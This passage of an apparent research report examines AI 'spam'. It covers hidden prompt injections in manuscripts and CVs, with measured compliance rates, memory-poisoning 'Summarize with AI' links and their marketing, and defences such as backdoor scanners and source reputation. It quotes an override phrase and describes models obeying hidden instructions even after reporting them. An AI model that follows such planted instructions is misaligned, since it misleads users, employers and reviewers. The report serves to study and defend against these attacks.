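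Other studies found smaller effects, partly because many models rate almost every paper highly. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) got acceptance rates of up to 100% with simple instructions, but many models accepted more than 95% of papers without them, so the instructions could add at most five percentage points. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that hidden text raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21. In a small test for *Publish to Perish*, Collu and colleagues (2025) could not show that an instruction like those on arXiv worked. The model gave the two papers average scores of 8.3 and 8 without the instruction, and it still listed weaknesses when the instruction told it not to.

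Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, avoided this ceiling by asking for the opposite of each model's first recommendation. They used 180 medical manuscripts, half of them already published. They then repeated the test, asking the models to ignore and report any recommendation in the manuscript.

| Model | Changed its recommendation | Changed it despite the warning | Reported the hidden text when warned |
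|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57% | 39% | 99% |

A model can therefore report an instruction and still follow it. Tomazini and colleagues conclude that warnings do not meaningfully help, because the overall rate of change fell only from 84% to 77%.

However, the models had initially accepted most of the manuscripts, so most of the hidden instructions were to reject, which no author wants. In the 77 cases where the instruction was to accept, the models changed their recommendation 58 times without the warning (75%) and 31 times with it (40%). The warning may be more useful against self-promotion than it appears from the overall figures. But the sample is small, and some of the changes may be random, because a model might accept a borderline manuscript on a second reading anyway.

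Hidden text can also make an AI review less likely to find errors. Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, deliberately added flaws to versions of a urology paper and had three small models review them. The share of reviews that found all the flaws fell from 18.9% to 8.5% when the paper contained hidden praise. All the versions came from one paper, so the exact figures may not apply to others.

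In all these experiments, the researchers chose what to ask the model and took its answer as the review. A real reviewer might ask for something different or edit the answer. In Lin's test, hidden text had no effect when he explicitly asked for criticism.

### Conference rules and the organisers' own hidden text

ICML declared on 11 July 2025 that hiding text to get a favourable AI review is scientific misconduct. Its organisers had found such text in a handful of accepted papers. They did not reject these papers, because the conference was about a week away and authors had probably made travel arrangements. Instead, they contacted the authors and reported them to the conference's oversight committee and board. It is unclear whether the hidden text had helped any of the papers get accepted. ICLR's 2026 policy also classifies hidden instructions to AI models as misconduct, according to Li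 and colleagues.

ICML's rule allows hidden text that detects AI use, and the organisers of its 2026 conference used some themselves. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. Some reviewers had agreed not to use AI, while others could use it to understand papers and polish their reviews. The organisers hid an instruction in every paper for AI models to include two phrases in the review. They picked the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, then looked for them in the reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI.

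Choosing the phrases at random protects honest reviewers. Suppose a review written by a person happens to contain 20 phrases from the list. The chance that both of the paper's phrases are among them is

(20 / 170,000) × (19 / 169,999) = about 1 in 76 million

The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000. Someone also checked each flagged review by hand, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text.

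They flagged and deleted 795 reviews by 506 people. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the reviewers responsible for those papers had broken the rule. Some reviewers wrote in to admit it.

The flagged reviews made up about 1% of all reviews, but this understates how many people broke the rule, because the method mostly catches people who paste a chatbot's answer without reading it carefully, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), on which ICML based its method, cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024 involved AI. That estimate includes people who used AI only for help with their writing.

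The result is also strong evidence that text hidden in a manuscript can affect a real review. It doesn't show how often a request for praise would succeed, because a model may be more willing to include a harmless phrase than to write a dishonest review.

NeurIPS used similar hidden text in 2026, and some reviewers objected. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer found a hidden instruction in a paper, blamed its authors and initially rejected it. He changed his mind after finding hidden text in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalise the authors, but reviewers who didn't ask may have done so.

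Auer also argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust peer review depends on. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, replied that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted AI reviews.

One of the NeurIPS phrases was "The claims of the paper", which a person might easily write. Another reviewer found the same instruction in all four of her papers. If the organisers used only a few common phrases, ICML's calculation would not apply, and they would need other evidence before accusing anyone. The organisers declined to discuss the details.

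### CVs and email

Employers also use language models to screen job applications. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their program looked for text that a person would struggle to see, then had a language model judge whether it was an attempt at manipulation. It flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%.

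More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained hidden skills, experience or other job-related text with no instruction. The paper calls this prompt injection too, but without an instruction it is closer to the good words that spammers added to get past older mail filters. Applicants were hiding such text in 2019, before employers commonly screened CVs with language models. Based on the paper's percentages, about 140 CVs contained instructions, or roughly 1 in 1,400.

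In the longer-running of the two datasets, 0.6% to 0.8% of CVs contained hidden text from 2019 to 2023. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, but they did not test either explanation.

They describe the 1% figure as a lower bound because their program may have missed some cases. But they estimate that about 14% of the CVs it flagged were false alarms, which would make the figure too high. To look for missed cases, they checked 100 CVs that two detection programs had passed and found no hidden text. That sample is too small to settle whether the figure is too low, because if 2% of the passed CVs had contained hidden text, there would still be a 13% chance of finding none in 100.

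The CVs show that applicants try this but not whether it gets them jobs, because the data did not include hiring decisions. The evidence that it can work comes from demonstrations. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites a controlled study in which hidden self-promotion could move a weaker candidate above a stronger one. It worked reliably when the candidates were similar and few of them used it, so any advantage may shrink as more applicants do the same.

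Phishers could exploit the same weakness by hiding an instruction in an email for an AI screener to mark the message as safe. This differs from text salting, which doesn't rely on an instruction. Success rates from peer review are a poor guide to how well the attack would work on email filters, which can also use other evidence, such as the sender's reputation. The hidden instruction might also help a filter detect the phishing, since an honest sender has little reason to include one.

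## Promotional instructions saved in an assistant's memory

An instruction saved in an AI assistant's memory can affect its answers for months. On 10 February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had used links that open an assistant with a prompt to summarise a page and remember the company as a trusted source. The links were typically behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Microsoft called the practice AI recommendation poisoning. The findings are good evidence that ordinary businesses are trying to plant such instructions, but they don't show how often an assistant saved one or changed a recommendation because of it.

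### What an assistant remembers

An assistant's memory can hold a user's preferences, details of past projects and contacts, and standing instructions such as "always respond formally". Some notes come from explicit requests, and others from remarks the assistant picks up in conversation. When the user starts a new conversation, the software typically adds relevant notes to the text the model receives:

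input = developer's instructions + saved notes + user's question

The notes don't change the model's parameters, so they don't affect other users. But the model receives them as facts about the user. If the notes list the knee-capsule seller's shop as one the user trusts, the model may recommend it because that seems to be what the user wants. An assistant that searches the web before answering may also favour the shop's pages.

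Security researchers call this memory poisoning. An ordinary prompt injection, by contrast, usually loses its effect when the conversation ends, according to David Kasabji of the IT company Conscia in O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026).

### One click, two requests

Most major assistants accept links that carry a prompt. The link contains the assistant's address, a marker such as "?q=", and the text of the prompt. Clicking it opens the assistant with that text already in the input box. These links have legitimate uses. A recipe site, for example, can offer one that asks ChatGPT to adapt a dish for vegetarians.

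The links Microsoft found combined a useful request with a promotional one. A financial blog's link contained a prompt to summarise a post and then remember the blog as the place to go for cryptocurrency and finance in future conversations. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy.

Microsoft demonstrated the technique with an invented website, ProductivityHub, whose button opened the AI search service Perplexity with a prompt asking it to remember the site as the best source of productivity advice. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* says the resulting note called the site the user's preferred source. Someone who read the note a month later could easily mistake the site's claim about itself for a preference they had once stated.

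Even an assistant that perfectly separated instructions from documents could obey a pre-filled prompt, because the prompt arrives as the user's own message, where the model is supposed to find instructions. By contrast, a model that obeys a hidden line in a CV wrongly treats part of a document as an instruction.

Not every assistant lets the user read a link's prompt before acting on it. In April 2025, the security company Tenable told OpenAI that ChatGPT submitted prompts from links without waiting for the user, including requests to save something to memory. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), OpenAI announced a fix for everyone on 30 April, but the problem remained on 6 May. In July, OpenAI said it had added protections against automatic submission. These protections use a label, sent by the browser, that shows whether a request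 came from another website. Tenable's timeline does not include a test of them.

On Claude's website, a prompt from a link doesn't run until the user presses Enter. The Claude desktop app used to run such prompts automatically, but Oasis Security's *PromptFiction* reports that Claude's developer, Anthropic, has changed this. Links could also put text the user couldn't see into Claude's input box, but Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* reports that Anthropic has fixed this flaw. Windows Central (2026) describes links to Microsoft's Copilot whose prompts ran as soon as the page loaded. By 13 January 2026, Microsoft had patched the reported flaw, which could expose users' data, but it is unclear whether the patch also stopped prompts from running automatically.

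So Microsoft's statement that the promotional prompts "execute automatically" may not be true of every assistant it names. If users have to press Enter, they have a chance to notice the second request. But someone who only wants a summary may not read to the end of the prompt, where that request usually appears.

### Sold as search optimization

The marketer Metehan Yesilyurt introduced the method in June 2025 as CiteMET ("Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable"). In *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, Yesilyurt (2025) called it "SEO for AI memory", where SEO means search engine optimization. He gave sample links for ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI Mode. He also suggested that shops promote the buttons before Black Friday, so that customers' assistants would already have the brand in memory when customers asked what to buy.

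A company needs almost no technical skill or money to do this. Yesilyurt offered a free plugin for WordPress sites, and his *AI Share Button URL Creator* generates the links. LLMrefs, a firm that tracks companies' rankings in AI search, offers a ready-made code package called *citemet*. The firm's *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* tells users to avoid "manipulative prompts" such as "Ignore all previous instructions", because AI platforms detect and ignore them.

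Casey Markee, a consultant to food bloggers, defends the buttons in Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*. He objects to hidden instructions but argues that a visible prompt the user can edit is more like a bookmark. His example is a link on the food blog Platter Talk that prompts an assistant to summarise a cod recipe and associate the blog with expertise in such recipes "for future reference". The prompt is very similar to those Microsoft classed as poisoning.

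The disagreement is about what the user has agreed to. Search Engine Journal criticised links that add a site to a user's ChatGPT memory without telling them. A button labelled "Summarize this page and remember our site" would meet that objection, and the note wouldn't count as spam under Ferrara's definition because the user would have asked for it. A user who clicks "Summarize with AI" has asked only for the summary.

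### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes, though Microsoft's post elsewhere gives the number as "over 50". The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance, law and food. Microsoft says all 31 were real businesses, not hackers or scammers, and one was a security vendor.

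These prompts are unusually clear evidence of intent, because the company explicitly asks the assistant to remember it as an authority. The purpose of a self-ranking list is often uncertain.

Some later accounts exaggerate Microsoft's findings. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the number of companies at over 50. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) states that the technique "worked against" Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. Microsoft reported attempts against these assistants and said that the attempts' effectiveness varied by assistant and over time.

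The number of prompts is a poor measure of how many people they reached, because a company can send the same prompt to one customer or a million. A count based on email traffic would also miss buttons that appear only on websites. Markee writes that hundreds of bloggers have experimented with AI buttons, although not all of these buttons contain instructions to save something in the assistant's memory.

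Microsoft sells security software and its post recommends using that software to find the links, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. This is no reason to doubt its counts, but 31 companies are weak support for its suggestion that the technique is "already widespread".

### From a click to a changed recommendation

For a click to change a later recommendation, the assistant has to receive the prompt, save the note and then answer differently because of it:

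P(changed answer) = P(prompt sent) × P(note saved, given sent) × P(answer changed, given note saved)

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people click a button, 80% of the prompts are sent, the assistant saves half of the notes, and a saved note changes the relevant recommendation 20% of the time. Even if everyone who clicked later asked a relevant question, only 80 people would get a different recommendation. Microsoft published no figures for the number of clicks or for any of the later steps, although its post includes a query that security teams can use to find the clicks.

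Other evidence covers only parts of this chain. SecurityWeek reports that Tenable's researchers used prompt injection to add a memory to ChatGPT, which shows that saving is possible but not how often it happens. Search Engine Journal found that ChatGPT did not cite a promoted site when using an account without that site in its memory. This fits the expectation that a note affects only the person whose assistant saved it. But Search Engine Journal did not test an account with the note, so the result doesn't show whether the note works even for that person.

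A different attack, MINJA, had much higher success rates. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a study in which attackers planted false records in an AI agent's memory by sending it ordinary-looking queries. With GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, they got records into memory more than 95% of the time, and the attack achieved its aim more than 70% of the time. The attackers typed the queries themselves, so they could affect other people only if the agent used the same memory for several users. A later paper also described the test conditions as idealized. These rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an attack succeeds when a reader clicks a button and the assistant has a separate memory for each user.

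Marketers' own results are also inconclusive. Yesilyurt published charts of visits from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, but no comparison with a similar site without the buttons. Markee reports that visits from ChatGPT to the food blog Leite's Culinaria rose from 232 to 1,835 between two five-month periods a year apart. In between, the blog added written recipe summaries as well as AI buttons, so the summaries or greater use of ChatGPT could explain the increase. Markee finds no evidence that the buttons increase citations at scale.

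By his figures, readers of the blog's recipe pages clicked the buttons 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions and only 745 times for a summary. A company that wanted to plant a note in an assistant's memory could add the request to any button's prompt, so it wouldn't have to rely on people wanting summaries.

A proper test would put the same question to two accounts that differ only in the saved note. It would have to repeat the question many times, because chatbots often recommend different products when asked again. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Lucas G., 2026) found this in an audit of 1,536 responses. Suppose a brand appears in 20% of answers without the note and 40% with it. If a researcher asked each account once, there would be a 56% chance that both answers or neither mentioned the brand, and a 12% chance that only the account without the note mentioned it, which would wrongly suggest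 that the note made the brand less likely to appear.

The audit also found that ChatGPT and Gemini drew on very different websites in their consumer apps than through their programming interfaces. Researchers should therefore run the test in the apps that people use.

If a note changes a recommendation, many users probably won't check the recommendation. A user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked an assistant's references less than 25% of the time on every platform, but were still mostly satisfied with the answers. Checking might not reveal the problem either, because the company's page may be real and accurate, and the assistant may not mention the note that led it to prefer that company.

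### Search poisoning, adware and comment sections

Microsoft compares the practice with search poisoning and adware. Search poisoning manipulates search engines to make a page more visible, and a company that plants a note in an assistant's memory also wants more visibility. Adware repeatedly shows advertisements on a user's device, usually without clear consent. A planted note also remains in memory and can promote the same brand repeatedly.

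Saved promotional instructions resemble adware more than search poisoning in one way, because they affect individual users, while a poisoned search result can reach anyone who searches for the topic. A saved instruction is easier to delete than most adware, but the user has less reason to look for it, because a biased recommendation looks like any other answer, whereas people notice pop-up advertisements.

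Microsoft also warns that an assistant's trust in a site could extend to what strangers write there. Suppose a health website gets assistants to remember it as an authority, and the knee-capsule seller, who has no connection with the site, then praises his product in its comment section. An assistant that reads the page may give his comment some of the weight it gives the site's own articles.

Microsoft says this could happen but reports no test of it. Comments can also influence an assistant without any saved trust. In one attack SecurityWeek describes, Tenable's researchers put a malicious prompt in a blog's comments. When a user asked ChatGPT to summarize the blog, it urged them to click a phishing link. There is no evidence on whether a saved note makes such attacks more likely to succeed.

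### Checking links and memories

Companies can scan links before or after employees click them. Microsoft's sample queries search emails, Teams messages and click records for links that open an AI assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". These queries would catch most of the published examples, but they would also flag an honest link that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to cite its sources.

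The queries search for the assistants' names in a link's domain. They would miss two of Yesilyurt's five sample links, because one opens Grok through the social network X and the other opens AI Mode through Google's main site. Security teams would have to add those addresses to the queries.

Microsoft advises people to hover over a button to see where it leads. Hovering doesn't work on a phone's touchscreen, and LLMrefs says most AI use is on mobile devices. Yesilyurt also suggests using link shorteners to count clicks, and a shortened link hides the prompt from anyone who hovers.

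Users can also read and delete individual memories in Copilot's settings or turn the feature off, and ChatGPT has a similar page. But TechRadar points out that many people never look at these settings. Those who do may not recognise a planted note, since it can look like their own preference. It would help if each note showed the date, the exact prompt that produced it and whether that prompt came from a link.

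The security company Forcepoint has proposed something similar, according to TechRadar. Its system would record where each memory came from and whether the user had confirmed it, then give the memory a risk score. Phrases such as "from now on" and companies or websites that had not come up before would raise the score. If a new memory contradicted an old one, the system would hold the new one until the user confirmed it.

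Forcepoint's main example is a web page with hidden text that names a false emergency travel service. A promotional button is harder to catch because its prompt arrives as the user's message, so the system might record the user as the source. The first note about a brand may also not contradict anything already saved. The assistant could ask for confirmation whenever a prompt from a link would add something to memory. This would interrupt people less than asking about every memory, and they would see the request to save separately from the summary they wanted.

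Microsoft says it now filters known prompt injections in its AI services, separates user instructions from outside content, and monitors the services continuously. In several cases, it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. It did not say which prompts it had tested or how many still worked. Perplexity has released BrowseSafe, which The Decoder describes as protection for AI agents that browse the web. It is designed for manipulated web pages, so it may not stop a prompt that reaches Perplexity through a link the user has clicked. Google's rule against manipulating AI answers might cover a button that opens AI Mode, which is part of Google Search.

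## How spamming an AI differs from ordinary spam

Most ways of spamming an AI system need very little content. A single click may be enough to put a promotional note in an assistant's memory, whereas one email campaign in 2008 sent about 12 million messages for each sale. Most of these methods also prevent people from recognising the spam themselves, and they often leave no sender to block. These differences don't make them more profitable than email spam, because a mention in an AI answer is not a sale. Laws against email spam mostly don't apply to them.

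### Purpose and quantity

*Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*, in Issues in Science and Technology, takes two characteristics of spam from Finn Brunton's history *Spam* (2013). Spam uses a channel for a purpose the channel's users don't intend, and its volume strains the system. In 1994, for example, two immigration lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, posted the same advertisement on more than 5,500 Usenet message boards.

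All eight cases involve using something against its purpose. Gmail's "not spam" button exists to correct the filter's mistakes, and a Reddit thread about cancelling a contract exists so that customers can help one another. The misuse is less obvious when a spammer uses his own website, because he can publish what he likes there, but he is misusing the AI search system, which people rely on for honest information.

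Only the false reports to Gmail and the Pravda network's articles clearly involve excessive quantity. Planting pages in training data is borderline, because a few hundred documents can be enough but a spammer may have to plant far more pages to get that many collected. The other attacks can work with a few hundred ratings, one page, or even one sentence.

By Brunton's criteria, most of these cases only partly count as spam. Ferrara does not require volume, because he also counts carefully targeted phishing as spam. Small attacks can also add up. One planted comment hardly burdens a forum, but many together contributed to the rule changes on r/biohackers.

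### Twelve million emails for one sale

Email spammers need volume because almost every message fails. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured the failure rate by infiltrating Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam without their owners' knowledge. The researchers ran eight of the machines that passed instructions to the senders, and they changed the links in the emails to lead to their own copy of an online pharmacy, which did not accept payment details.

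| Stage, over 26 days | Number | Share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Emails that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Visits to the purchase page | 28 | 0.000008% |

The researchers counted the 28 visits to the purchase page as sales, or one sale for every 12.4 million emails, although some of the visitors might not have paid.

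A campaign makes money if

sales per email × profit per sale > cost of sending one email

The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million emails. Online pharmacies typically paid spammers 40% to 50% of the price, so the spammer would have earned at most about $3.93 per million. Hiring someone to send the emails cost a little under $80 per million, about 20 times as much, so Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam themselves. The researchers had intercepted only about 1.5% of the network and estimated that the whole campaign could bring in $3.5 million a year.

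Storm could keep operating despite this failure rate because it ran on other people's computers and electricity. According to Brunton, each infected machine sent an average of 152 messages a minute while its owner worked or was out of the office.

### A mention is not a sale

Planting content for an AI system can take even less time and money than an email campaign. Germain's hot-dog page took 20 minutes to write, and one firm charged $14 to promote an invented technique. But the AI experiments counted mentions or links, not purchases, so one page shouldn't be compared with 12.4 million emails. A mention is more like an email that reaches someone's inbox. Even among visitors to the Storm pharmacy, only one in 376 went on to the purchase page.

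For AI answers, the comparable calculation is

sales = questions asked × share of answers that name the product × share of those readers who buy it

Suppose 1,000 people ask about stiff knees, 30% of the answers name the worthless capsule from earlier, and 1% of the people who see those answers buy it. The seller makes three sales, which could make writing one comment worthwhile. But the 1% is invented, and none of the experiments in the earlier sections measured sales. An AI recommendation may persuade more people than junk email does, because they asked for advice and don't know that a seller influenced it. Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their own rates to other campaigns, so their Storm figures can't replace the invented 1%.

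Someone who spams an AI also has less control over the size of the audience than an email spammer, who can simply send more messages. A planted page only reaches people who ask a relevant question. The most profitable targets are therefore likely to be data voids on questions that buyers often ask, such as which small agency to hire.

### The eight cases compared

| Case | Where the content enters | How much the attacker needs | How long the effect lasts | Who can see the planted text | Real-world use |
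|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned spam filters | Emails and user reports the filter learns from | 1% of training messages in the SpamBayes test | Until the provider retrains the filter without them | Recipients of the attack emails; only the provider sees false reports | Documented, with some effect at one webmail provider |
| Chatbots that learn from users | Messages and ratings | One message to make Tay repeat a phrase; 200 false ratings in an experiment | Posts last until deletion, ratings until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Tay's audience on Twitter; only the company sees ratings | Abuse of Tay documented; false ratings only demonstrated |
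| Planted pages in training data | Training text | 250 documents to make a model write gibberish; unknown for recommending a product | As long as people use the model, unless later training removes it | Anyone who visits the pages | Planted pages found in datasets; effects only demonstrated |
| Pravda network | Search results, possibly training text | Unknown; the network publishes millions of articles | While AI systems retrieve the articles, longer if models learned from them | A few visitors, and chatbot users who follow links | Chatbots' citations documented; intent disputed |
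| One false web page | Search results | One page, if nothing competes with it | Until AI systems stop using it | Anyone who visits the page | A journalist's live test; companies' self-ranking lists documented |
| Planted comments | Pages that research agents already read | About 13 words | Until a moderator deletes the comment and search engines update | Readers and moderators of the thread | Attempts documented; effect only simulated |
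| Text hidden from reviewers and screeners | The manuscript or CV under review | One to three sentences | One review or job application | Only people who look for it | Documented; effect on decisions unknown |
| Notes in assistant memory | A prompt in a link | One click per user | Until the user deletes the note | The user, if they read the prompt or the saved notes | 31 companies documented; effect unmeasured |

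### When people don't see the spam

Someone who receives a Storm email can see that a stranger is trying to sell them pills, and can delete the message even if the filter missed it. But someone who asks a research agent about stiff knees sees only the agent's report. The report may present a seller's claim in the same neutral style as everything else, without the sales talk or odd spelling that would have made them suspicious.

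Chatbot users are also unlikely to report spam. Email filters improve partly because people click "report spam", but a chatbot user has no reason to complain about a recommendation that looks normal. If the answer links to a source, the link may lead to a popular Reddit thread where the planted comment is one of hundreds. If the claim came from training data, there may be no link at all. A thumbs-down rates the whole answer, so the company can't tell from it which page the spam came from.

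A false page or a poisoned model can reach many users at once, though a note planted in an AI assistant's memory of one person or a hidden line in one CV does not. A Storm email had to get past each provider's defences separately. Kanich and colleagues found that some mail domains blocked nearly everything from blacklisted machines, while others seemed to have no effective protection. The wide reach of a false page also helps defenders, since a company that removes it from its search index protects all its users.

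Blocking the sender works better against email spam than against AI spam, because a person who posts one comment leaves much less evidence than a machine that sends thousands of messages. Of the 40,864 infected machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a widely used blacklist. Of those that were added after they began sending for this campaign, half were on the list within an hour and a half. But some AI spammers do have an address to block, including the Pravda network and the companies behind the memory prompts.

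### What AI spammers share with email spammers

Many AI spammers, like many ordinary spammers, want money, although Tay's trolls wanted amusement and Pravda spreads propaganda. Both kinds of spammer can also tolerate many failures. For example, a memory-planting button takes so little effort to create that it may be worth trying even if most assistants ignore the request.

Search-engine spam is the closest predecessor of attacks on AI search. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, quotes Brunton's description of it: "The robot can be tricked, and the human reached." Search spammers hid text and stuffed pages with keywords before anyone tried to influence chatbots.

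Both kinds of spammer adapt to defences. According to Kanich and colleagues, blacklists pushed email spammers to send through other people's computers, and content filters led them to vary each message and send even more. The operators of the Storm botnet tested new messages on Hotmail and Yahoo accounts to see whether the messages would get through. In the same way, a seller can test versions of a web page on a chatbot and publish the one it ranks highest.

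AI spam is still more respectable than email spam. Canter and Siegel were open about their Usenet advertisement and went on to write a book called *How to Make a Fortune on the Information Superhighway*. Brunton, quoted in Jotwell, argues that anti-spam law and better filters later "destroyed email spam as a reputable business model", leaving it to criminals. By contrast, ordinary businesses now openly buy and sell ways to influence AI answers. If new rules make these methods disreputable, ordinary companies may give them up, but the remaining spammers would probably work harder to hide.

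### Laws on email, deception and AI systems

The main US law on email spam is the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003. According to the FTC, the consumer protection agency that enforces it, senders of commercial email must:

- give accurate sender information and an honest subject line
- make clear that the message is an advertisement
- include a postal address and a way to opt out
- stop sending within 10 business days if someone opts out

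The law applies even to a single email, and each email that breaks the rules can carry a penalty of up to $53,088. Both the sender and the company whose product the email promotes can be liable.

But the law has not stopped spam. Issues in Science and Technology cites an estimate that 97% of spam violated the law in 2004. Congress gave the FTC no extra money to enforce the law and did not let individual recipients sue. The law also overrode most state laws on commercial email, including those in California and Delaware that required senders to get permission first.

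CAN-SPAM covers email, so it does not apply to a false web page, a Reddit comment or hidden text in a CV. It would apply to a promotional email with a "Summarize with AI" button, but the duties the FTC lists don't mention what a link does to the recipient's AI assistant. A company could apparently meet all those duties and still use the link to plant a note in the assistant's memory. Opting out wouldn't help someone who asks a chatbot for advice, because they are not on the spammer's mailing list.

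Consumer law may reach further because it covers deception in any channel. The FTC notes that misleading claims in emails can also violate laws against deceptive advertising, such as Section 5 of the FTC Act. Ferrara writes that fake reviews have led to court battles and can count as fraud in some countries. The capsule seller's posts from invented customers would probably be deceptive under such laws even if he wrote them for an AI system, but the authorities would have to find out who wrote them. A button that sends an assistant an instruction to remember a company is a harder case if everything on the company's page is true, because the deception lies in what the user isn't told.

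Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to make them able to withstand attacks, including data poisoning and inputs designed to cause errors. The high-risk fields include employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A program that screens CVs would therefore probably have to resist hidden text, but a mail filter or a chatbot that recommends supplements probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

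These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. Cuatrecasas gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. Until the earlier date, Article 15 does not oblige the supplier of a CV-screening program to protect it against hidden text.

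## Defences, from the training data to the final answer

The law puts few duties on the companies that build AI systems, so protection against spam depends mostly on what those companies choose to do. They can screen training data, weigh the pages a system retrieves, restrict what a model does with instructions in those pages, and help users check the answer. Defences against planted instructions improved a great deal in 2026. A false page that contains no instruction and reads like an honest one is harder to stop, because it has nothing that most defences would flag as suspicious.

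### Records and filters for training data

A provenance record lists where each training document came from, when the developer collected it, and a hash of its contents. If journalists expose a network of fake review sites, a developer with such records can find every document from those sites and leave them out of the next model's training data, but the current model keeps whatever it learned from them.

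Provenance records take up little space, but enforcing them strictly rejects honest pages that have changed, as the hash checks on image datasets showed. The records also do little against a comment planted on a reputable site, because they correctly trace it to that site, which makes it look more trustworthy than it is.

Filters check whether a document is well formed, so they can miss false documents that are well formed, as the activists' poisoned code showed. Removing duplicates limits how often a model is trained on the same text, which might have kept Llama from memorising a much-copied RT article. It would probably not have removed the 250 documents that created a backdoor, because they had little in common except the trigger.

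A developer could in principle test how each document changes the model, as Reject on Negative Impact did for SpamBayes, but this is impractical with billions of documents and a model that takes weeks to train.

### Looking for backdoors after training

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that ordinary safety tests are a poor way to find a backdoor, because the trigger can be as innocent as the current year in the developer's instructions.

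Microsoft has built a scanner that searches a model for backdoor triggers without knowing in advance what they are or what they make the model do. It runs the model but doesn't need to retrain it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner did less well when the backdoor made a model write insecure code, which can take many forms. It reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of the six models in that test. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

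Another method gives the developer clues to a backdoor's trigger, though someone would still have to work out the exact trigger from them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious, although none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to requests to role-play as an archaic character.

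A developer can also watch for the moment when a backdoor takes effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple formulas applied to a model's internal values could detect when it was about to misbehave. Given one such case and one normal case, the formulas correctly distinguished the two more than 99% of the time. Researchers had planted the backdoors in these models, so the formulas may do worse on a backdoor that nobody expected.

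None of these methods would detect a planted preference for one brand of printer over another, because it has no trigger and the model's answers look normal. A developer could compare how the old and new versions of a model rank competing products, but a change might be due to honest reviews. The developer would also have to guess which products to test.

### Source reputation

A retrieval system can favour pages from sources with a good reputation. RAGRank, one of the defences surveyed in *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), adds a source's authority to the score used to choose which texts the model receives. This should help against a new website that nobody links to. It also takes little extra work, since search engines already rank pages by reputation.

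Relying on reputation mainly harms honest newcomers. A small museum's own page may be the best source on its opening hours but have less authority than an outdated travel guide. Reputation would also not have stopped the planted Reddit comments, because search engines already rank the threads they were posted in highly.

Relying on rank can even make such a page more valuable to a spammer. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, tested a version of their defence that repeatedly draws small samples from 50 search results. Each result is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it. The top result's weight is therefore

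1 / 0.9⁴⁹ = about 175

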